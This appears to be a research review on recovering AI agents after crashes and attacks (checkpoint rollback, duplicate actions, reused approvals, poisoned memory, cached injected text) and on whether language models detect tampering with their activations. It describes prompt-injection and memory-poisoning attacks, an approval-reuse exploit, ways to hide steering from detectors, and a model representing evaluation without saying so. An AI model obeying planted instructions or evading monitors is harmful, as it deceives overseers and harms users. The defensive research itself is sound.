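Banks and other online services prevent duplicates by ignoring a second request that carries the same reference as the first. This works for ordinary programs because they resend exactly the same request. A language model writes the request again each time. Rounding in the processor may change the wording, even on settings meant to make the model's output repeatable.

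Zheng and colleagues tested this with a coding agent and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten runs that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten runs without a restore. They also found reports of repeated or stale actions, including duplicate emails and charges, for all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. Bob may also cause the crash on purpose, and each further crash could earn him another $500.

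Restoring a checkpoint can also restore an approval that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager gives an agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data. The agent deletes the data, and a dishonest employee then restores the agent to the moment after the approval. The agent has the approval again and no record of using it, so the employee can direct it to delete someone else's data. This attack worked in both attempts against a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine, but failed against a service that kept its own list of used approvals.

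The harness could prevent the simplest duplicates by creating the reference number itself and storing it outside the checkpoint, so that the restored agent has to reuse it. Duplicates could still occur if the agent changed the request, for instance by splitting the payment in two.

### Why a safe retry is not recovery

A fixed reference number prevents a second payment, but the agent can't tell from it whether the first one went through. An agent that assumes it did may leave the bill unpaid. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) measured this difference in November by crashing an agent's software at chosen points. (A request is idempotent if sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once.) The full system recorded every action, gave each one a fixed identifier, and queried the target service after a crash to find out what had happened.

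The full system caused no duplicates in 200 cases where a crash or a repeated request could have caused one, while each of three simpler systems caused 117. Xu then removed one safeguard at a time. Without the query to the service, the system still caused no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where it crashed just after acting, it could not determine whether the action had happened. Without the record of actions, it recovered from 200 of 300 crashes instead of all 300.

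Because of its safeguards, the full system handled about one seventh as many actions per second as the least protected one. This probably overstates the slowdown for a live agent, because Xu replayed saved model responses and so left out the seconds a model spends writing each request. A more serious drawback is that the full system did not mark an action as finished unless it had stored evidence of it, so when Xu made the storage fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

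The replayed responses also mean that a repeated request was always identical to the first, which is exactly what a restored agent can't guarantee. ACRFence is a design for that case. It would sit between the agent and its tools and record every action that can't be undone. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new request with the record and choose one of three responses:

- If the new request means the same as an old one, ACRFence returns the old result without repeating the action. The agent that tries to pay Bob again gets the original confirmation.
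- If the meaning has changed, for example because the money would go to someone else, ACRFence blocks the request until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of work.
- If the request reuses a spent approval, ACRFence warns the agent before it tries.

Zheng and colleagues have demonstrated the problem but have not yet built this defence. The comparison is its weak point, because a model has to decide which differences matter and an attacker may try to mislead the model. The record might also omit an action that finished just before a crash, so the system would still need to query the service.

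### Holding actions back, and making amends

Another approach delays actions until the harness has checked the whole job. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent change temporary copies of its files, and holds messages, payments and other outward actions in an outbox. It also tracks which sources the agent derived each result from. When the job ends, it checks everything together, then either applies the file changes and releases the actions or discards both.

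Cordon can catch problems that aren't visible in any single step. Suppose an agent investigates a breakdown, reads a log that contains a password, writes a summary and prepares to post it in a company chat. Reading logs and posting summaries are both normal, but the summary may contain the password. Cordon can detect this risk because it has traced the summary back to the log.

Chen and colleagues tested 45 jobs that each included a harmful action. An unprotected agent carried out all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the jobs around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, which makes the perfect score weaker evidence of its effectiveness. Holding actions back also doesn't work when the agent needs the result of one action to take the next. For example, an agent that books a flight and then a matching hotel can't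 leave the flight in the outbox, because it needs the confirmed dates to book the hotel.

Cordon can't cancel an action once it has left the outbox. If a crash leaves it unclear whether the action was delivered, Cordon sends it again only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise it marks the action for review or for a compensating action, such as a refund or a correction, that offsets the original. Compensation may be incomplete. A refund depends on the payee's cooperation or the bank's rules, and a second email can apologise for leaking a password, but the recipients will still have seen it.

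### Rewinding to try another way

Rollback is much safer when the agent changes only files that the harness controls. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's conversation and working folder together each time the model makes a decision. When the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. AgentRewind then restores both the conversation and the files and adds the note, so the agent is less likely to repeat its mistake.

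In one task, an agent had to repair a program and then catalogue a set of image files, six of which were damaged on purpose and had to stay that way. It ran the cataloguing tool with the wrong setting, and the tool overwrote the six files with valid images. An agent that carried on could not recreate the originals and met 9 of the 10 requirements. One that restarted from the beginning 26 times lost its finished repairs and met 8. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before the mistake, kept its repairs, and met all 10.

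On 82 engineering tasks, AgentRewind raised the success rate of GPT-5.4 from 62.2% to 87.8%. The researchers also resumed each of 50 stuck runs twice from the same state. The agent recovered in 30% of them with AgentRewind and 8% without it. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark from another team, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. After each submission in the 82 tasks, the test software reported which requirement the agent had failed to meet. Few real jobs provide such reliable feedback, and without it an agent may not detect that it should go back.

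Zhuang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Restores the files but not the conversation | 65.9% |
| Restores both but keeps no note | 51.2% |
| Restores the conversation but not the files | 43.9% |

Restoring the conversation alone was worse than never rewinding. The restored conversation reflected an earlier stage of the job, but the agent's files still contained the results of the abandoned attempt. The payment example has the same mismatch, with the bank's records in place of the files.

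### Planted instructions and lost privileges

Rollback alone is not enough after an attack, because the agent may meet the same planted text again. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines rollback with restrictions on what the agent may do. It filters everything the agent reads, checks each proposed action, and sorts tools into five levels of risk. If it attributes an action to planted text, it blocks the action, restores the last checkpoint and removes the most dangerous level of tools still available. The first step removes tools that destroy data, and the next three remove network access and the ability to run commands and write, leaving the agent able only to read.

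SafeHarness restores one level of access after a run of safe steps, for example five in a row. An agent that has lost both destructive tools and network access would regain the network after five safe steps and the destructive tools after five more. This prevents one false alarm from permanently restricting an agent.

A run of safe steps is weak evidence that the cause has gone. The rover could directly measure whether every obstacle was far enough away before it returned control to its neural network, but an agent can take five harmless steps while a hostile note remains in its memory. If the attacker's text triggers one attempt every six steps, the agent will have full privileges each time. One of those attempts will probably get past the checks eventually, as with a controller that keeps retrying rejected commands. A safer rule would also require the harness to find and remove the text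 that caused the alarm.

Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness on 200 tasks with simulated tools, without attacks and under five types of attack. The table gives the share of runs with unsafe behaviour for a standard agent using the model DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Protection | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| None | 51.2% |
| A filter on inputs and outputs | 47.2% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 40.7% |
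| SafeHarness | 28.7% |

Across three agent designs and two modes of the model, SafeHarness cut unsafe behaviour by 14 to 24 percentage points. Just telling the model to be careful achieved almost half of that reduction for the standard agent. The figures combine all of SafeHarness's defences, so they don't show how much rollback contributed. They are also poor evidence about restoring privileges, because the standard agent took at most five steps per task and would rarely have had time to regain any.

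Attacks that planted false memories were among the hardest to stop. When the attacker inserted invented conversation history into an agent that learns from experience, about 56% of runs were unsafe even with SafeHarness. SafeHarness's snapshots include the agent's memory, but restoring the latest one helps only if the false entry was added after the snapshot was taken. DeLorean, the recovery system for drones, discards its latest recording period for the same reason. An agent may need to go back much further, because a planted entry can stay unused for weeks.

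### What a rollback has to restore

After a compromise, a complete rollback has to cover at least four places where the attacker's text or its effects can remain:

| What to restore | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Files | The agent builds on damaged or altered work |
| Conversation | Planted instructions and abandoned plans keep influencing the model |
| Long-term memory | A false note returns in a later job |
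| The inference server's cache | The model still uses text that the conversation no longer contains |

The cache is the least obvious. To save time, the inference server (the computer that runs the model) can keep the model's intermediate results for text it has already processed, and process only the new text at each turn. If the harness deletes part of the conversation but the server keeps the old results, the deleted text still affects the model's output.

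Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, measured the effect in seven open-weight models. In each test, an agent had to send a confidential file to an approved recipient. The agent first explored an attempt in which a document, a tool or a user supplied the attacker's address. The application then rejected that attempt and removed it from the conversation. Zhang and Yang then gave the model the same new text, once with the old cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the cleaned conversation.

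The agent sent the file to the attacker in 25 of 63 tests with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt one. When the researchers replaced only the attacker's address in the old cache with neutral words of the same length, all 25 failures disappeared, so the cached address was the cause. An instruction to distrust rejected content reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them, because nothing in the cache marks which content the application has rejected.

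Two models failed all nine of their tests and three failed none, and the fault arises only when an application reuses one session's cache after a rollback, so the figure of 25 in 63 does not estimate how often this happens in practice. Servers such as vLLM, which reuse stored results only for text in the new request, are not affected. Zhang and Yang could not tell how commercial providers' hidden caches behave. Where the repair applies, it takes little effort, since the server can cut the cache back to the last approved point without disturbing other users.

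Long-term memory is harder to repair. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a memory that never overwrites anything and saves numbered versions, so that an agent can return to an earlier one. Going back removes a false note, but also every good note written since. A more selective repair has to find everything derived from the false note. If an agent saves a false note on Monday that a supplier has changed its bank account, summarises its notes on Tuesday and pays the new account on Wednesday, deleting Monday's note leaves the summary and the payment. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that recovery must cover such derived items, and should record which ones it checked and which lie outside its control. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, most systems can't list the decisions that a poisoned record affected.

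A rollback should leave some records unchanged, including the log of completed actions and the list of used approvals. If the harness restored these too, it would recreate the double payment and the reusable approval. Shah and Kathrotia keep these records in a separate store that the agent can't modify, and link each checkpoint to the matching version of the server's cache. They tested this on 120 runs with injected faults and 120 without. Their records revealed 98.3% of the faults with no false alarms, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone. As with Cordon, the researchers chose faults that their system was designed to record.

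### When to stop for a person

Automatic recovery makes sense when a wrong attempt costs only time, as it does for an agent rewriting files in its own folder. It is much harder to justify for payments, deletions and messages. Suppose that after a crash the probability that a payment went through is p. A duplicate would cost D and a missed payment would cost L. Paying again without checking has an expected cost of pD, and doing nothing has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, so paying again is better only if

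p < L / (D + L).

If a duplicate payment loses $500 and a missed one brings a $30 late fee, retrying is worthwhile only if p, the probability that the first payment went through, is below about 6%. An agent that crashed after sending the request can seldom be that sure the payment failed. Asking the bank is better than guessing, because the bank's answer settles whether the payment went through. If the bank can't answer, a few dollars' worth of someone's time still costs little compared with the likely loss from paying again.

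Rollback also can't correct a bad decision that the agent would make again. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. The agent that renamed itself Alex Turner needed someone to tell it that it had asked the wrong person.

Stopping to ask a person has weaknesses. If a large bank's systems fail, thousands of agents may need the same answer at once, as Waymo's cars did when San Francisco's traffic lights went out. People who approve hundreds of routine requests a day may also stop reading them. Harnesses can limit both problems by asking only about actions that they can't undo and whose outcome they can't check, and by letting unrelated work continue while they wait. The request should state exactly what the agent has already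 done, because someone who sees only "Pay Bob $500?" after a crash has no reason to refuse a payment that may already have gone through.

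## Language models that detect tampering with their own activations (2025 onwards)

An attacker who controls the software that runs a language model can change the model's behaviour by altering its activations, which are temporary values that weight checksums don't cover. Researchers have therefore tested whether models can detect such changes themselves.

Between a model's layers, a list of several thousand numbers represents each token. Some directions in this list correspond to concepts, and adding one makes the model more likely to write about that concept:

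h′ = h + αv,

where h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the direction and α is the strength. Researchers call this steering, and developers use it to test models and adjust their behaviour. It amounts to fault injection inside a running model. The added direction is the fault, the altered activations are the error, and an answer about bread to a question about tax would be the failure.

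### Injecting a concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which first appeared in October 2025, tested whether nine of Anthropic's Claude models could report such injections. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) calls the method "targeted digital neurosurgery".

To find the direction for bread, Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations just before it answered. Subtracting the average for the same prompt with other words removed whatever the prompts had in common. In the test itself, the prompt explained that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and that some trials would be controls with no injection. It then asked whether the model detected a thought and what the thought was about. A response counted as a success if it met four conditions:

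- The model reported an injected thought.
- It named the right concept.
- It reported the injection before mentioning the concept.
- The response was coherent.

Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best, and Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. The other models succeeded less often, and the more capable of them were not reliably better. None of the nine gave a false alarm in 100 control trials, which by the 3/r rule puts each model's true false-alarm rate below about 3%. The models usually failed to report weak injections and produced garbled text under strong ones. In one failed trial, the injected concept was "ocean", and the model denied any injection but added that the ocean remained calm.

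The third condition, that the report comes first, is the important one because an injection makes the model write about the concept. After a sentence or two, the model could infer the injection from its own text. It did this in one response, first denying any injection and then correcting itself after the word "amphitheaters" had appeared for no apparent reason. If the report comes first, the text contains no such evidence yet, so the information must have travelled through the activations.

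In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's answer where it made no sense, and the model later described it as an accident. When Lindsey also injected the direction representing "bread" into the activations for the preceding text, the model accepted the word as intentional. An attacker who can alter both text and activations may therefore be able to make a model treat planted words as its own.

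### Signals that don't reach the answer

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection in the open-weight model Gemma3-27B to two groups of internal features. "Gate" features produce the default answer, "no". "Evidence carrier" features respond to injected directions and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different carriers, but the carriers act on the same set of gates.

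The ability to detect injections comes from the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma reported an injection in 42% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. The researchers also tested OLMo, whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. OLMo still had the same problem after training on example answers, and its false alarms nearly disappeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

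Later training also seems to suppress correct reports, perhaps because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar gap in a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen. They injected a concept while the model processed the first turn of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking the model about it. The wording of the first turn was fixed, so the only trace of the concept was in the model's cached results from that turn. A rejected payment address or instruction can survive an agent's rollback in the same kind of cache.

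With no background information, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then calculated what the model would have answered if it had stopped at each earlier layer. Around layers 58 to 62 of 64, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100%, and the gap between injected and control trials was widest. The last two or three layers sharply reduced both.

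Adding a document to the prompt that explained how a model could access its earlier states raised the probability of "yes" after an injection to 39.9%, while the false-positive rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points, to 0.8%. This large gain did not carry over reliably. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document cut balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. Qwen's best score, 84%, came from a vague question preceded by meaningless filler text.

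### Other explanations for a "yes"

An injection might simply make a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and the injections did not produce more "yes" answers. But counting answers can hide a bias. If d is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and these are the only two answers, then

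P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Suppose an injection adds 6 to d on every question. For the control question "Is the Earth flat?", d might rise from −12 to −6, which would raise the probability of "yes" from 0.0006% to 0.25%, and the model would still answer "no". For the question about injected thoughts, d might rise from −3 to 3, which would raise the probability of "yes" from 5% to 95%. A general bias toward "yes" would then look like excellent detection of injected thoughts, because it would barely affect the control question.

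*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared the scores directly in small open models and found that a general push towards "yes" explained all the apparent detection. Larger models may differ, as the paper acknowledges, and the Gemma results suggest that some do. The Gemma study took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between them in both directions. In 23% of the pairs, both directions triggered a report. A single "yes" direction can't explain this, because if pushing one way makes "yes" more likely, pushing the opposite way should make it less likely.

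*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent responses and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). However, both named the right concept less than 14% of the time, and three-quarters of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is.

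Lederman and Mahowald's extra controls also show that an injection can easily produce false claims. In 29% of coherent responses at one of the better settings, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. They still think the effect is real at some layers, where Qwen reported an injection in itself more often than it made any of these false claims.

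*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a third kind of trial to the original injection test, in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept but the researchers left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had passed the original test, but both often labelled these new trials as injections. When the researchers offered "prompt manipulation" as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models may therefore be detecting anything irregular, including an odd prompt.

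Singh and colleagues mainly ask whether such detection counts as introspection in a strong sense. They point out that a program could report tampering whenever the activations exceeded a certain size, with no self-knowledge. Such a program could still work well as a monitor. But mistaking an odd prompt for altered activations matters in practice, because the remedies differ. Planted text has to be removed from the conversation, while altered activations mean that someone may control the server.

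In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated the main experiments on a wide range of models and called the overall results "fairly messy". Shiller argues that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection in open models, so companies with stronger private models need to show that their models differ.

### From detection to recovery

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, tested whether a model can return to its task while steering continues. They asked 38 "explain how" questions and steered each answer towards an unrelated topic, adjusting the strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability but began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. Its first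 attempt scored 0 and its second 75, although the second included an irrelevant law from optics.

Such recoveries were rare. Llama restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and about half of the restarts improved the answer, so the recovery rate was

7.4% × 51% ≈ 3.8%.

Four smaller models recovered in less than 1% of responses. These figures exclude responses in which a model drifted back to the topic without announcing a restart. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses. When prompted to stop and get back on track if it went off topic, Llama restarted in 31.7% of responses and recovered in 14.8%. About half of its restarts helped, with or without this prompt.

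The researchers also identified 26 internal features that behaved differently depending on whether an answer matched its question. Disabling them reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while disabling random features did not reduce it. The features therefore contribute to recovery, but most recoveries happened without them.

Two controls separate the decision to restart from what follows:

- **Reading off-topic text.** The researchers gave an unsteered Llama the beginning of an off-topic answer and let it continue. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matching test, and about 95% of its restarts succeeded. The text alone is enough to trigger a correction, so a restart is weak evidence that the model detected the injection itself.
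- **Continuing from on-topic text.** With steering on, continuations scored 8.7 with no earlier text to follow and 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage. The model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. On-topic text therefore explains about half of the improvement, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

McKenzie and colleagues trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on examples of answers that corrected themselves. The model then restarted its answers more often, but the proportion of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. They did not steer the model during training, so a different method might do better.

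Even very good detection may not help a model resist tampering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report injections into their activations. The detection rate of the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, rose from 7.9% to 95.5% on concepts absent from its training, with no false alarms. The researchers then steered five of the trained models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the wrong answer more often than before training. For Qwen, the rate rose from 21.2% to 34.8%.

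Part of the reason is that strong steering often made the untrained models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer clearly. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also suggest that the detection signal leads to a report but does not cancel the injection. The training also raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen complied with, even without steering, from 1% to 23%, and lowered the score of another model, Gemma 2 9B, on a set of mathematics problems from 83% to 13%.

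### Self-reports as a monitor

The table gives the main detection results. The models received injections of different strengths, and a dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Model | Reported an injection | Reported it and named it correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | About 20% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, best layers | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0% |
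| Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen-32B, informative document | 39.9% | – | 0.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, trained to detect | 95.5% | 71.2% | 0% |

Without special training, most of these models would miss more than half of the injections, even though the prompts described the injections and asked about them, and the researchers chose favourable layers and strengths. A deployed model would not have this help. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested real detection.

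The control trials are also too few to show that alarms would be trustworthy. Even 100 control trials without a false alarm can't rule out a 3% false-alarm rate. At that rate, as with robot failures, most alarms would be false if tampering were rare. If an attacker tampered with 1% of conversations and the model detected 20% of injections, about 94% of its alarms would be false.

An attacker could choose injections that are hard to detect. Fonseca Rivera and Africa show that, if normal activations vary in a bell-shaped pattern, the best possible detector depends on

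signal-to-noise ratio = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v),

where Σ describes how much the activations normally vary in each direction. A push of 4 units gives a ratio of 4 in a direction where the normal spread is 1, but only 1 where the spread is 4. An attacker can therefore hide a change where the activations already vary a lot, much as a slow GPS attack hides within a drone's normal error. Real detectors may have further gaps. One of the trained models detected about 90% of directions made the same way as those in its training, but only 1% of directions made by another standard method.

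Self-reports can also fail when the change is in the text. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) describes tests that altered a model's answer while the model was writing it. The text after the change became less predictable to all 19 models, so each had registered the change internally, but almost none reported tampering. Most answers went off course, and some models repaired the text without comment. Models that mentioned the oddity attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake by the user.

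A model that detects steering still can't tell whether the steering is hostile, because its activations don't record who made the change or why. Developers may steer a model towards honesty or away from harmful answers, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that a model's resistance to steering could interfere with these uses as well as with attacks. The operator's software could log authorised steering and raise an alarm only when the model detects steering that doesn't match any entry in the log.

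The monitor also shares its activations with the model it is monitoring, so a single fault could affect both. Robot failure detectors that read a policy's own features have a similar weakness. An attacker who can inject a concept may also be able to strengthen the gate features that make the model answer "no". It would be safer for separate software to read the inner layers, where the signal in Qwen-32B was much clearer than in the model's answer.

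Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe another's activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. This is evidence that a tool outside the model can find information that the model's output omits, though auditing a model before release is a different task from detecting an attack on a deployed one.

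An operator could check for tampering more directly by running the same text through an intact copy of the model on a second computer and comparing the activations, allowing for small rounding differences. This check needs no interpretation and would detect changes in any direction if they were larger than the rounding error, but applying it to every response would roughly double the computation. Checking a random 5% of responses would take far less computation and would probably expose a persistent attacker, but it would miss most single injections.
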